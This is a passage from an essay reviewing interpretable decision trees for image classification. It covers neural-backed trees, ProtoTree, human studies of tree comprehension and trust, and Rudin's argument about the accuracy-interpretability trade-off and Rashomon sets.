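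With a stronger backbone, a wide residual network, the neural-backed tree scored 97.55% on CIFAR-10 whether it used one path or all of them, compared with 97.62% for the network alone. Using a single path instead of all of them lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points on CIFAR-100 but by 3.3 points on TinyImageNet, a larger drop than with the ResNet-18. On ImageNet, the tree scored 76.60% with an EfficientNet backbone, and the network alone scored 77.23%.

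### ProtoTree: testing for parts of the object

A neural-backed tree compares class scores, which say nothing about what is in the picture. Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, designed a tree called ProtoTree whose tests refer to visible parts, such as a bird's red chest. Its backbone, a ResNet-50, turns the image into a 7×7 grid of patches, each described by 256 numbers for birds and 128 for cars. Every node holds a prototype, which is a list of the same length. The node finds the patch closest to its prototype and sends the image right, towards "present", with probability

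$$p = e^{-\text{distance}} .$$

A distance of 0.1 gives a 90% probability of taking one branch, and a distance of 0.69 makes the two branches equally likely. The node searches the whole grid, so the part can be anywhere in the frame. This removes the main weakness of tests on fixed pixels.

Nauta and colleagues train the backbone and the prototypes together as a soft tree. They then remove the leaves that hardly favour any class, along with the prototypes that only led to those leaves. They replace each remaining prototype with the nearest patch from a training image so that readers can see it. These patches are so close to the learned prototypes that accuracy practically doesn't change.

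ProtoTree was tested on photographs of 200 bird species and 196 types of car, and compared with published networks not designed to be interpretable.

| Model | Birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| One ProtoTree | 82.2% | 86.6% |
| Three ProtoTrees | 86.6% | 90.3% |
| Five ProtoTrees | 87.2% | 91.5% |
| Best uninterpretable network in the comparison | 87.5% | 93.8% |

The single tree is five points behind on birds and seven on cars. Averaging five trees nearly closes the gap on birds, but a reader then has to check up to 45 prototypes for one prediction. A single bird tree has about 200 prototypes, and its average path has 8.3 tests. Sending each bird image down one path instead of every path lowers accuracy by at most 0.13 points, so the short path accurately describes how the tree chose the label.

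How well people understand the tests on that path is less certain. A prototype is a picture of a patch, and it doesn't show whether the match depended on colour, shape or texture. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers on such models, lists this among the field's open problems. Nauta and colleagues themselves found that prototypes near the root were sometimes hard to interpret, probably because one patch has to divide many species into two groups.

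*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) asked people to rate how similar the patches matched by ProtoTree looked. Their ratings had a correlation of only 0.06 with ProtoTree's similarity scores. Participants also judged whether the tree's predictions were correct by looking for a step they disagreed with, and they were right 52.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did understand decision trees, since they got 86.5% on a simple example.

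*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the HIVE questionnaires ask for finely graded ratings of vague qualities, which people give inconsistently. That criticism is fair for the similarity scale, but it doesn't explain the near-chance result on the yes/no question. A smaller study, *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022), also suggests that ProtoTree's prototypes are unclear. It asked 15 people to identify which of ten classes a set of prototypes represented. They succeeded 55% of the time with ProtoTree and 98% with ProtoPNet, an earlier prototype model without a tree.

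### A sparse tree on a small network

The trees of Wan and colleagues replace only the last layer of a network. In 2025, Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán replaced the last three layers with a sparse oblique tree in *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*. They trained LeNet-5 on Fashion-MNIST and kept only its convolutional layers, which output 400 numbers per image. They then used tree alternating optimization (TAO) to train the tree to give the same labels as the full network.

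Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán also changed how TAO keeps the splits sparse. The usual version applies the same penalty to a weight at every node. Because the root handles all 60,000 images, an extra weight there can easily prevent enough errors to outweigh the penalty, so the root ends up with many more weights than the nodes below. Their version multiplies the penalty at each node by $n^\alpha$, where $n$ is the number of training images that reach it. At $\alpha = 1$, the penalty is proportional to the number of images, and the weights spread more evenly over the tree.

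The best tree has only 11 splits and 12 leaves, and labels 88.3% of the test images correctly. LeNet-5 itself scores about one percentage point higher. The tree closes about half of the gap between an ordinary tree on pixels and the best network cited earlier, which scores 96.91%. It still scores below XGBoost's 90.81%, mainly because its backbone comes from a weak network.

On the same 400 features, CART's best tree used 5,567 nodes and reached 76.6% accuracy, below the 80% of an ordinary tree on raw pixels, so neural features don't help every tree. The ResNet-18 features that worked so well on CIFAR-10 come from the end of a deep network, where one weighted sum per class is enough to find the label. The LeNet-5 features come before three more layers of weighted sums, and a tree that tests one feature at a time approximates those layers poorly.

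The sparse tree makes some of its decisions easy to inspect. The root uses 122 of the 400 features to separate shoes and bags from clothes, though some dresses end up with the shoes and bags. Further down, one node uses only 32 features to tell sneakers from bags. Each convolutional feature depends on a limited area of the image, so the researchers could map which parts of the image these 32 features depend on. The map highlights the top left, where a bag has a corner and a shoe has empty space above its front. When the researchers drew the missing corner onto an oddly shaped bag that the model had labelled as a sneaker, both the tree and the original network labelled it correctly.

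### Has the opacity moved into the backbone?

This successful edit is good evidence that a tree on neural features can give people accurate information about a model. The path is also short, and it is part of the computation that produces the label. With ten classes, a balanced binary tree needs only three or four tests per image. If the tree labels a frog as a truck, the path shows whether the error happened at the split between animals and vehicles or further down. ProtoTree can also expose a model's reliance on the background. One of its nodes separated a grey catbird from a black tern by testing for a green leaf, because the terns in the training photographs usually had sky or water around them.

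But a decision can be complex even when its path through the tree is short. In *Exploring layerwise decision making in DNNs*, Mouton and Davel (2022) show that the tree shrinks as more of the network's layers process the image first. They trained networks with ten hidden layers of 100 ReLU units each on MNIST. For every image, they recorded which units in each layer were on (had an output above zero), then fitted a separate CART tree to each layer's on/off patterns.

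| Hidden layer | Different patterns among 55,000 images | Splits in the tree | Test accuracy of the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54,739 | 4,682 | 89.60% |
| 2 | 52,265 | 1,341 | 95.67% |
| 3 | 26,357 | 184 | 97.47% |
| 4 | 5,236 | 33 | 97.77% |
| 10 | 196 | 9 | 97.81% |

A tree needs at least nine splits to separate ten classes. By the last layer, the network has already done almost all of the sorting. After the first layer, most of the sorting remains to be done, and the tree that does it is too large to read. These digits are much easier to classify than photographs, but the same reasoning applies to the neural-backed tree on CIFAR-10. It replaces a layer of 5,130 weights in a network of 11.2 million, so more than 99.9% of the weights stay in the backbone.

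The sparse tree on LeNet-5 does better by this count. It replaces layers with 59,134 weights and leaves convolutional layers with only about 2,600. Even so, each of the tree's 400 inputs depends on a 16×16 block of pixels through two rounds of filtering and pooling. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán acknowledge that the precise meaning of such a feature is difficult to understand. Like saliency maps, their maps show which part of the image a feature depends on, but they follow exactly from the network's layout and the weights of the split.

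Removing the backbone doesn't solve the problem. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) describes how to convert a convolutional network, including its pooling layers, into a tree that tests weighted sums of the original pixels. Each ReLU unit becomes a test of whether the unit is on. Even for LeNet-5, a path has thousands of tests, and a person couldn't follow it any more than they could follow the network.

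Another objection to the neural-backed tree is that it gives a useful summary of the network's class scores but doesn't explain them. As Wan and colleagues point out, the score of an inner node is the average of the scores of the classes below it. Anyone with the network's ten class scores can therefore compute every score in the tree without looking at the image or its features again. The node that separates animals from vehicles, for example, only checks whether the animal classes score higher on average than the vehicle classes.

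Wan and colleagues also name the nodes afterwards, using WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from specific to general. Each node gets the closest term that covers all the classes below it. A node covering cat and dog is named "mammal", for example, but nothing in training requires it to respond to mammals. With a weaker network, the clustering even grouped frogs, cats and airplanes, which no sensible name covers.

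Wan and colleagues tested the names on classes that the tree had never seen. The node for animals and vehicles sent 74.79% of images from 71 new classes to the correct side, while the original network chose a class on the correct side for 66.08%. The name therefore describes something real, but it is wrong for a quarter of these images. Another tree sent 88% of photographs of seashores towards vehicles with blue surroundings, mostly ships, although there was no vehicle in them. The node had learned to rely partly on water, which its name doesn't reveal. (Wan and colleagues also ran surveys in which people used the trees to spot errors, with better results than for saliency maps.)

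It is also unclear whether the tree uses only one path. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) describes its usual mode as combining the predictions from all paths. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán go further and call soft trees in general a black box, because they use every weight for every input. This criticism is weaker here than for the soft trees with linear leaves, since each class has a single leaf and the winning path is easy to show. The single-path version avoids the problem, but its accuracy is 0.3 points lower on CIFAR-10 and nearly three points lower on CIFAR-100.

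These trees make the last step of a deep network readable, and ProtoTree and the sparse tree also give clues about the features. None of them is interpretable in the way a small ordinary tree is. A person with only the tree and a new photograph cannot work out the label, because the backbone must first compute the features that the tree tests.

One way to give every test in a tree a clear meaning is to write it in words. Some trees test for named concepts such as "wheel", and *Extracting Interpretable Concept-Based Decision Trees from CNNs* (Chyung, Tsang and Liu, 2019) built one from a network's activations. *MYOPIA* (Mesabah, Elmansoury and colleagues, 2026) tried written tests with vision-language models, which answer questions about images. A language model wrote a tree of questions for each of four datasets, and people corrected it. The vision-language model then answered one question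 at a time until a single class remained. On CIFAR-10, GPT-4o was right 76.0% of the time with the tree and 87.9% when it chose directly from the list of classes. All three models did worse with the tree on all four datasets.

The loss on CIFAR-10 is about what small errors would add up to. In a small sample, GPT-4o answered 92.3% of individual questions correctly, and an image needs about 3.4 answers. If errors are independent, the chance of getting all of them right is $0.923^{3.4} \approx 0.76$. A wrong answer permanently excludes the correct class, whereas a neural-backed tree that uses all paths can still recover. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models would probably make fewer mistakes. That would raise the tree's accuracy, but the reader would still have to trust a large network to answer each question.

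## Can people use a tree that is large enough to be accurate?

People can follow a single path through a large tree, but experiments on how well people understand a whole tree used trees with at most 11 leaves. An accurate tree built on pixels has hundreds of leaves, and a reader can follow its tests without learning what any of them means. Trees built on a neural network's features are much smaller, and their steps have names. In one set of surveys, people identified misclassified images more often with such a tree than with saliency maps, but they also accepted many of the tree's wrong answers.

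### A path of ten pixel tests

Here is an invented path through a Fashion-MNIST tree of depth 10. The 784 pixels are numbered row by row from the top left, and brightness goes from 0 (black) to 255 (white).

| Test | Pixel | Row, column | Threshold | Value in this image | At or below the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 603 | 22, 15 | 12 | 148 | No |
| 2 | 66 | 3, 10 | 5 | 93 | No |
| 3 | 412 | 15, 20 | 87 | 61 | Yes |
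| 4 | 255 | 10, 3 | 20 | 134 | No |
| 5 | 677 | 25, 5 | 41 | 0 | Yes |
| 6 | 98 | 4, 14 | 156 | 171 | No |
| 7 | 485 | 18, 9 | 203 | 190 | Yes |
| 8 | 412 | 15, 20 | 33 | 61 | No |
| 9 | 740 | 27, 12 | 118 | 125 | No |
| 10 | 190 | 7, 22 | 64 | 70 | No |

The path ends at a leaf labelled "shirt". Anyone can check the path in a minute or two and name a change that would alter the outcome. For example, if pixel 190 had the value 64 instead of 70, the image would go to the neighbouring leaf, which might be labelled "coat".

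Pixel 412 lies to the right of the centre, and it could be darker than 87 because the fabric is dark, because there is a fold, or because the background shows between the sleeve and the body. The tree treats all three cases alike, so a reader can't tell from the test which one applies. The meaning of the first two tests is easier to guess, since cloth low in the middle rules out most trousers and cloth near the top rules out most shoes. By the seventh test, the reader would have to know which garments are still possible and how they differ at the pixel being tested.

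Pixel 412 is also tested twice, and a reader has to combine the two tests to see that its value must lie between 34 and 87. Upadhya and Cohen warn that repeated tests on the same feature make it harder to understand what the tree has learned about that feature.

Better training can make a tree more accurate without making its tests any clearer. In *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation*, Liu, Wang and Matwin (2018) trained ordinary CART trees to imitate a deep network's class scores, which raised accuracy by about one to five points at the same depth. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, their tree still compares single pixels with thresholds.

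Following a path, understanding the whole tree and knowing what its tests mean are therefore separate abilities. In this example, a reader can follow the path, but understanding the whole tree would mean taking in up to 1,023 such tests, and the reader would still have to guess what most of them mean.

### How large a tree can people read?

People can follow a path even when the tests have no meaning. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) gave 1,000 online participants a decision tree, a small neural network or a logistic regression, which turns one weighted sum into a probability. The inputs had names like "a" and "b", so participants could not draw on knowledge of the subject, much like a reader of the pixel tree. They worked out the model's answer for one input, then worked out the new answer after one of the numbers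 changed slightly.

Slack and colleagues measured how hard each question was by counting the operations a computer needs to answer it. Their trees take three operations per test and two at the end, so a path of five tests takes 17 operations and a path of ten takes 32. As the count rose, people took longer and made more mistakes. They did better with trees and logistic regressions than with neural networks. The largest networks were too difficult for them, even though these had at most five inputs, compared with 784 for a single hyperplane split on Fashion-MNIST.

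Understanding more than one path is harder, even in a small tree. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) tested 69 students, data-mining experts and other computer specialists, 52 of whom finished the survey. The 11 trees had 3 to 11 leaves and classified animals by features such as feathers and fins.

| Task | What people had to do | Correct answers | Average time |
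|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Find the label for one animal | 97.6% | 17.8 s |
| Validate | Check a statement about a class against the tree | 96.0% | 15.9 s |
| Explain | Say which features must change to get another label | 87.7% | 27.3 s |
| Discover | Find an unusual property, such as a bird that can't fly | 72.8% | 25.9 s |

The last task required people to scan most of the tree and compare its leaves, and they got more than a quarter of the answers wrong. Experts answered 89% correctly and students 64%, a much wider gap than in the first task.

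For a single classification, the position of the relevant leaf mattered most. Moving it deeper significantly increased the time people needed in 13 of 18 comparisons, but didn't make their answers less accurate. Slack and colleagues describe six studies of decision sets, which are collections of if-then rules. The 900 participants also took longer with more complex sets, but their accuracy didn't fall significantly. Most people could therefore probably get through ten tests correctly if they took their time.

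When Piltaver and colleagues asked people to rate whole trees, however, the average rating had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves. More than 90% of people found a tree with 4 leaves easier to understand than one with 10. They caution against extending their results to large trees, which they think people rarely use. A full tree of depth 10 has 93 times as many leaves as the largest tree they tested.

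They also compared a tree with meaningful names for its features and classes to one with random names. On a scale from −3 to 3, people preferred the meaningful names by 1.54 on average, and 4 leaves over 10 by 1.92. These are opinions from one question each, but they suggest that losing the names can be almost as bad as more than doubling the size of the tree. This matters for images because pixel tests have no meaningful names.

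A tree may not be the easiest format to understand. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, compared trees with if-then rules, rules based on weighted sums, and decision tables, which list combinations of conditions with their outcomes. Business students who had never used any of these formats answered faster, more accurately and more confidently with the tables. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, in *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees*, report that larger models in this experiment also led to slower, less accurate and less confident answers.

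None of these experiments used images. The image tree closest in size to the trees in these experiments is the sparse tree on LeNet-5 features, which has 12 leaves and gets 88.3% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST. But its first test combines 122 features, each computed by a network. A tree can become more accurate by using more tests or more complicated ones, and the experiments suggest that both make it harder to read.

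### Does seeing inside a model help people catch its mistakes?

One reason to want a readable model is that people might notice its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, with four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and people saw either its weights or only its predictions. Everyone got the same predictions for the same apartments, so only the presentation differed between groups.

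People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they didn't follow its good predictions more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box, even though the model predicted more accurately than they did.

Two apartments in the first experiment had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. People who could see the weights were less likely to correct these mistakes. A second experiment with lower prices gave nearly the same result.

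The later experiments suggest that information overload was the cause, since the weights seem to have drawn attention away from the apartment itself. People who saw the weights corrected the model's mistakes better than in the first two experiments when they had to estimate the price themselves before seeing the model. In the last experiment, some people also saw a note that an apartment was unusual, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared.

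It isn't clear how far this applies to trees that classify images. A person who sees a boot labelled "shirt" can tell without an explanation that the label is wrong, but few people can tell the price of an apartment at a glance. The risk is greater when the image is hard to recognise, because ten pixel tests could distract people from the picture, as the weights distracted them from the bathrooms. A sensible precaution would be to have people label the image themselves before they see the tree's path.

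### What people did with neural-backed trees

Wan and colleagues consider a model interpretable if a person can tell when it has made a sizable mistake, a definition they adopted from Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues. They ran three surveys on their neural-backed tree, which replaces the last layer of a network with a tree of named steps. All three surveys used CIFAR-10 and compared the tree with an ordinary ResNet-18, whose predictions came with saliency maps.

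In the first survey, people saw three images and had to find the one the model had misclassified. For the tree, they saw the path without its final step, such as "animal" with a probability of 90% followed by "mammal" with 95%. For the network, they saw saliency maps and class probabilities. They found the misclassified image in 237 of 600 responses with the tree and in 87 of 600 with the saliency maps.

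Wan and colleagues describe this as nearly three times better, but someone who picked one of the three images at random would be right about 200 times in 600. People got only 37 more than that right with the tree and 113 fewer with the saliency maps, so most of the difference comes from how badly they did with the saliency maps. Wan and colleagues explain that these maps usually highlight the main object whether or not the label is right. That would make people guess, but it doesn't explain why they did so much worse than guessing. Perhaps the maps or the probabilities made the misclassified images look especially convincing.

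The survey also made the task harder by hiding the tree's last step. About 37% of the tree's errors happen there, as when it correctly reaches "mammal" but then confuses a cat with a dog. If the survey images had the same share, about 222 of the 600 responses concerned errors that people couldn't see. If people guessed in those cases, they would have got about 74 right, and 163 of the other 378 responses, or 43%, would have been correct. If they got none of the hidden errors right, they would have got 63% of the visible ones right. Either way, people missed a large share of the visible errors. In the *HIVE* study of ProtoTree, another tree on neural features, people judging whether predictions were correct also did little better than chance.

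The second survey used CIFAR-10 images at a quarter of their usual resolution. Without help, people labelled 163 of 600 correctly, or 27%. Wan and colleagues then showed them the blurred image with two conflicting suggestions, one from the tree with its path and one from the network with its saliency map.

| Label | Responses that chose it | Share of responses | Share of images where it was right |
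|---|---|---|---|
| The tree's | 312 | 52% | 30% |
| The network's | 167 | 28% | 30% |
| Neither | 119 | 20% | 40% |

With the suggestions, 255 of 600 responses were correct, or 42.5%. Always following the tree would have given 30%, so people didn't just accept its suggestions. They probably used them to narrow the options and then looked at the picture again. But no group saw the two labels without explanations, so the paths and saliency maps may have contributed nothing to this improvement.

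### Trust and warranted trust

Wan and colleagues report that 52% of responses agreed with the tree, although only 30% of its predictions were correct. They call this an improvement in trust, but it could also be misplaced trust. The tree and the network were equally accurate on these images, yet people chose the tree's label almost twice as often as the network's.

Trust is warranted if people accept a model's answers when they are right and reject them when they are wrong. Let $a$ be the share of the tree's correct predictions that people accepted and $b$ the share of its wrong ones. The survey results imply

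$$0.3\,a + 0.7\,b = 0.52 .$$

Even if people accepted every correct prediction ($a = 1$), they must have accepted 31% of the wrong ones too. If each image got the same number of responses, at least 132 of the 312 responses that agreed with the tree were wrong. If people couldn't tell correct predictions from wrong ones, $a$ and $b$ would both be 52%. The published totals don't show which of these cases is closer to the truth. To find out whether an explanation makes trust more warranted, a study has to measure $a$ and $b$ separately and check whether the gap between them grows.

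The path may have persuaded people without adding any information. Wan and colleagues give the example "Animal, Mammal, Cat", but anyone who sees the label "cat" already knows that a cat is a mammal and an animal. The path lacks the probabilities that could have shown where the tree was unsure, so it makes the label look like the result of careful reasoning. A more favourable explanation is that the path might have encouraged people to check first whether the blur looked like an animal, which is easier than recognising a cat.

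The third survey asked people which of two "experts" they trusted, one explained by the tree's path and the other by a saliency map. They could also choose neither. Wan and colleagues used only images for which both models predicted the same label. Of the 374 people who chose one of the two, 65.9% preferred the tree. The share was 73.5% on misclassified images.

Both models gave the same wrong label for those images, so the tree's advantage was larger where trusting it was a mistake. Some people may have chosen the tree because its path made the mistake visible and so seemed more honest. But people were asked which expert they trusted, and we can't tell from their answers whether they chose the tree for that reason or because they believed its label.

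These surveys give only weak support for the tree to someone who relies on the model's labels. The tree helped people find errors slightly more often than chance, but it also made them more willing to accept its predictions, including many wrong ones.

### A split on blue backgrounds

The best case for transparency on CIFAR-10 comes from reading a single split, not from following a path. For each split in a convolutional tree of depth 6, Bertsimas and colleagues used gradient descent to create one image that the split would send as strongly as possible to the right, and another for the left. They placed these images next to the three real photographs that produced the strongest response on each side.

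One split separated images with a blue background from images with a blue object. Bertsimas and colleagues suggest that this helps tell animals from vehicles, because many cats and dogs in CIFAR-10 appear against blue backgrounds, while blue objects tend to be cars or trucks. They found similar colour rules at many other splits. The tree had trouble learning shapes and patterns, which they think explains much of why it was less accurate than deep networks.

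A rule about blue backgrounds is a shortcut that works only if objects appear against the same kinds of background in new photographs as in the old ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rule correctly separates animals from vehicles in 80% of the training images. It will also be right for about 80% of the test images, because they come from the same collection. In photographs where background colour has nothing to do with the object, it would be right half the time. People can discover this problem by looking at the split, but not from the test accuracy, which is the same whether the tree has learned to recognise animals or only what usually surrounds them.

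A developer can inspect the splits this way one at a time and stop at a suspicious one, without understanding the whole tree. Bertsimas and colleagues borrowed the technique from research on deep networks, but the result is easier to interpret in the tree because each split works directly on the photograph.

However, Bertsimas and colleagues report clear patterns for only some of the splits on CIFAR-10. For a similar tree that distinguishes men from women in celebrity photographs, they selected 6 splits, out of 31, whose weights formed meaningful shapes. And because the trees are soft, a reader who knows that one split responds to blue still can't tell how much the final label depends on it.

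A neural-backed tree can also help developers find problems in the data. Wan and colleagues searched ImageNet for photographs where the tree was confident at most steps but very unsure at one. About half of the photographs they show from this search contain two objects, such as two different animals, either of which could be the correct label. When they searched by the ordinary network's uncertainty instead, the results didn't point to ambiguous labels.

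Any explanation of what a split responds to is a hypothesis until someone tests it. Wan and colleagues tested theirs with images from classes their tree had never seen. In their most accurate CIFAR-10 tree, the split between animals and vehicles sent 80–95% of these images to the expected side. Bertsimas and colleagues report no such test for the blue split, and six photographs and two artificial images are weak evidence. A good test would use equal numbers of animals and vehicles, each photographed against both blue and other backgrounds. If the images divided by background, the split would be relying on the shortcut.

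## Must interpretable models always be less accurate?

Interpretable models are not always less accurate. When the data are a table of meaningful measurements and the outcome depends partly on chance, such as whether a borrower will default, a small readable model often predicts as well as any other. This is not true of photographs. On CIFAR-10, no model that a person could trace from the pixels to the label comes near the accuracy of a deep network. Cynthia Rudin, an influential critic of the idea that interpretability reduces accuracy, also treats image recognition as a separate kind of problem.

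### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Rudin calls it "a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability. The claim is mainly about structured data, meaning tables with columns such as age or number of arrests. Rudin argues that if such data is well prepared, deep networks, boosted trees and forests often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules.

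COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again, draws on more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, its true and false positive rates are similar to those of a list of three rules produced by a learning algorithm. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three. But COMPAS is a weak baseline, because experts designed it by hand instead of training it on data.

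In 2018, FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to predict loan defaults with a black-box model and then explain it. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compare several methods on the competition's data, which have 23 features, in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*. Boosted trees got 72.3% accuracy, an eight-layer neural network 72.2% and logistic regression 73.1%. A model that adds up a few small risk scores, which they count as interpretable, got 73.8%. Each figure varied by about two points between test samples, so these differences mean little. A single decision tree with seven leaves got about 72%.

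Interpreting a model can even help raise accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting fires and explosions in New York's manholes, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Interpreting the results, correcting the data and training again produced larger improvements.

Rudin's explanation for such cases is the Rashomon set, named after a film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crime. For a class of models $\mathcal{F}$, it is the set

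$$\{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \theta \},$$

where $\hat{L}(f)$ is the share of training examples that model $f$ gets wrong, $\hat{f}$ is the best model in the class and $\theta$ is a tolerance. If the best model is wrong on 28% of the examples and $\theta$ is 0.01, every model that is wrong on at most 29% belongs to the set. Finite data often allow many different models to do almost equally well. Rudin argues that a set this large probably contains at least one model that people can read.

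The Rashomon set, meaning the models about as accurate as the best one, can be large without containing a simple model. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, therefore add the condition that every complex model has a simple one within a certain distance. Under that condition, a Rashomon set that contains a complex model and everything within that distance of it must also contain a simple model. They also suggest running several standard algorithms and checking whether they perform alike, as an easy way to guess whether the set is large. On CIFAR-10, scores range from 30% for a single tree to 99.5% for a vision transformer, so this check doesn't suggest a large Rashomon set there.

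### How noise favours simple models

In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) trace the large Rashomon sets of many tabular datasets to noise in the labels. Two people with identical records may have different outcomes, and no model can tell them apart. The paper's mathematics covers problems with two classes.

First, noise makes a model's measured error less certain. Suppose each label is flipped with probability $\rho$. A model that was wrong with probability $e$ is now wrong with probability

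$$e' = e + \rho(1-2e),$$

and the variance of its error on a single example is $e'(1-e')$. With $e = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.2$, the error rises to 0.26 and the variance from 0.09 to 0.19.

Second, a higher variance makes overfitting more likely. Let $R$ be the set of models whose error on new data is close to the best possible, and $\sigma^2$ the largest variance among them. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model in $R$ satisfies

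$$L(f) - \hat{L}(f) \le \frac{2}{3n}\log\frac{|R|}{\delta} + \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\log\frac{|R|}{\delta}},$$

where $L(f)$ is the error on new data and $n$ is the number of training examples. If the variance in the example is the largest one and $R$ stays the same size, the noise makes the second term 46% larger. This is only an upper limit on overfitting, but the experiments agree with it. When the researchers added noise to four real datasets, CART trees of a fixed depth showed a wider gap between training and validation accuracy.

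Third, an analyst who notices this gap switches to simpler models. On the same four datasets, the best tree depth in cross-validation fell as the noise increased.

Fourth, a larger share of the models in a simple class are close to the best in that class. With ten yes/no features, there are 40 trees with a single test, since each feature allows four ways to label the two leaves. There are 12,960 full trees of depth 2, if no path repeats a test. Most of the extra trees are bad, because adding tests to a bad tree rarely makes it good. Semenova and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the share of good trees falls with depth, and they found the same decline on 14 datasets. With so many good models to choose from, the analyst may find an even simpler one.

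The fourth step compares simple models with the best simple model, so it can't show that simple models match complex ones. That claim depends on the third step, where the simpler class did at least as well on validation data.

Noise also shrinks the differences between models. By the formula above, a gap of $d$ between two models' error rates becomes $(1-2\rho)\,d$. If a complex model is wrong 10% of the time and a simple one 15%, flipping a fifth of the labels raises their error rates to 26% and 29%. Both models lose accuracy because the flips can't be predicted, but the complex model loses more.

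Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to larger Rashomon sets is mostly experimental. When they flipped up to a quarter of the labels in 12 datasets, the number of good trees of depth 4 increased on average.

### What Rudin says about images

In the original article, Rudin grants that in computer vision "deep learning has major performance gains", but claims in the same sentence that "some forms of interpretability can be imbued directly into the models without losing accuracy". Rudin also writes that "sparsity in pixel space does not make sense", and that the choice of algorithm affects performance for raw inputs such as pixels and sound files.

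Rudin had in mind prototype networks, which, like ProtoTree, compare parts of a photograph with parts of training images. These networks were about as accurate as the ones they were built from, but they keep the deep backbone. Rudin was therefore not claiming that a small tree of pixel tests could match a deep network on images.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, distinguishes more sharply between tables and images. Rudin disputes Breiman's view that accurate models generally have to be complex, arguing that it is untrue for noisy problems, where the same input can have different labels. Vision is not noisy in this sense, because if a picture contains a chair, "it always contains a chair". Rudin expects a weaker Rashomon effect on such problems, and notes that extremely complex neural networks dominate vision and language but "haven't made a dent"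 in many noisy problems.

*Disciplining Deliberation*, a 2024 paper on trade-offs in machine learning, defines the trade-off as the case where no accurate model is interpretable. Whether it exists then depends on how much lost accuracy one tolerates and which models one calls interpretable. An ordinary pixel tree counts as accurate only with a tolerance of about 17 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10. A neural-backed tree needs a tolerance of only 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, but its backbone has 11 million weights. In the 2025 paper, Rudin describes simple models as small enough to fit on an index card or a sheet of paper, and no deep backbone meets that standard. For images, people can therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether there is a trade-off, because they disagree about what counts as interpretable.

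Rudin also objects to comparing CART, an algorithm from 1984, with a deep network from 2018 and concluding that interpretable models are less accurate. CART is greedy and may miss a better tree, so its score isn't necessarily the limit for pixel trees. But this can't explain most of the gap on CIFAR-10, because even trees with all their weights trained together and every pixel available to each split reached only 53%.

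Rudin and colleagues describe the handwritten digits of MNIST as a partial exception. Almost any method performs well on MNIST, they say, because the classes lie far apart, even though the labels are not noisy. This overstates how well single trees do. The CART tree of Bertsimas and colleagues got 86.00% on MNIST and XGBoost got 97.74%, so the tree made about six times as many errors.

Rudin and colleagues do expect a trade-off when a simple model has to imitate a complicated one that someone has already chosen. The simple model then has a single target with no noise, so few other models will match it. Frosst and Hinton's distilled tree was trained this way, and on MNIST it remained about 2.5 points behind the network it imitated. Recognising objects in photographs seems similar to me, because the labels follow a complicated rule that people apply consistently but can't write down.

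### A noisy table where an ordinary tree falls short

If noise were enough to make simple models competitive, an ordinary tree should do well on hospital records. Bertsimas and colleagues also tested this kind of data, using 14 risk factors, including age, vital signs and blood tests, to predict which of 70,887 intensive-care patients from the MIMIC-IV database would die.

They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

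| Model | AUC on MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|
| CART | 67.43% |
| Hyperplane tree | 74.00% |
| Random forest | 74.70% |
| XGBoost | 75.06% |

The last three models work in very different ways, but their accuracies are within about one point of each other, as one would expect if the Rashomon set is large. CART is 7.6 points behind XGBoost, so it lies outside the set unless the tolerance is very wide.

Rudin and colleagues cite experiments in which CART rarely found a tree in the Rashomon set, even after many attempts on different samples of the data. On their view, the hospital data may well allow a small, accurate tree that CART failed to find. The choice of AUC may also have hurt CART, because a tree gives all patients in a leaf the same risk and so can't rank them. The seven-leaf credit tree, by contrast, matched the black boxes on accuracy, which doesn't require ranking within a leaf.

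The hyperplane tree closes 86% of the gap to XGBoost, but this doesn't confirm Rudin's claim, because the tree averages the predictions of many leaves, as the hyperplane trees for images do. Smaller versions did worse. Full trees with 16 leaves averaged at most 70.76%, and adding eight leaves raised this to 72.58%. A fair test of Rudin's claim would run a modern optimised tree, or a sum of simple curves with one for each risk factor, on the same patients, and this comparison includes neither. It shows that a greedy tree falls short even on noisy data, but leaves open whether a more accurate readable model exists.

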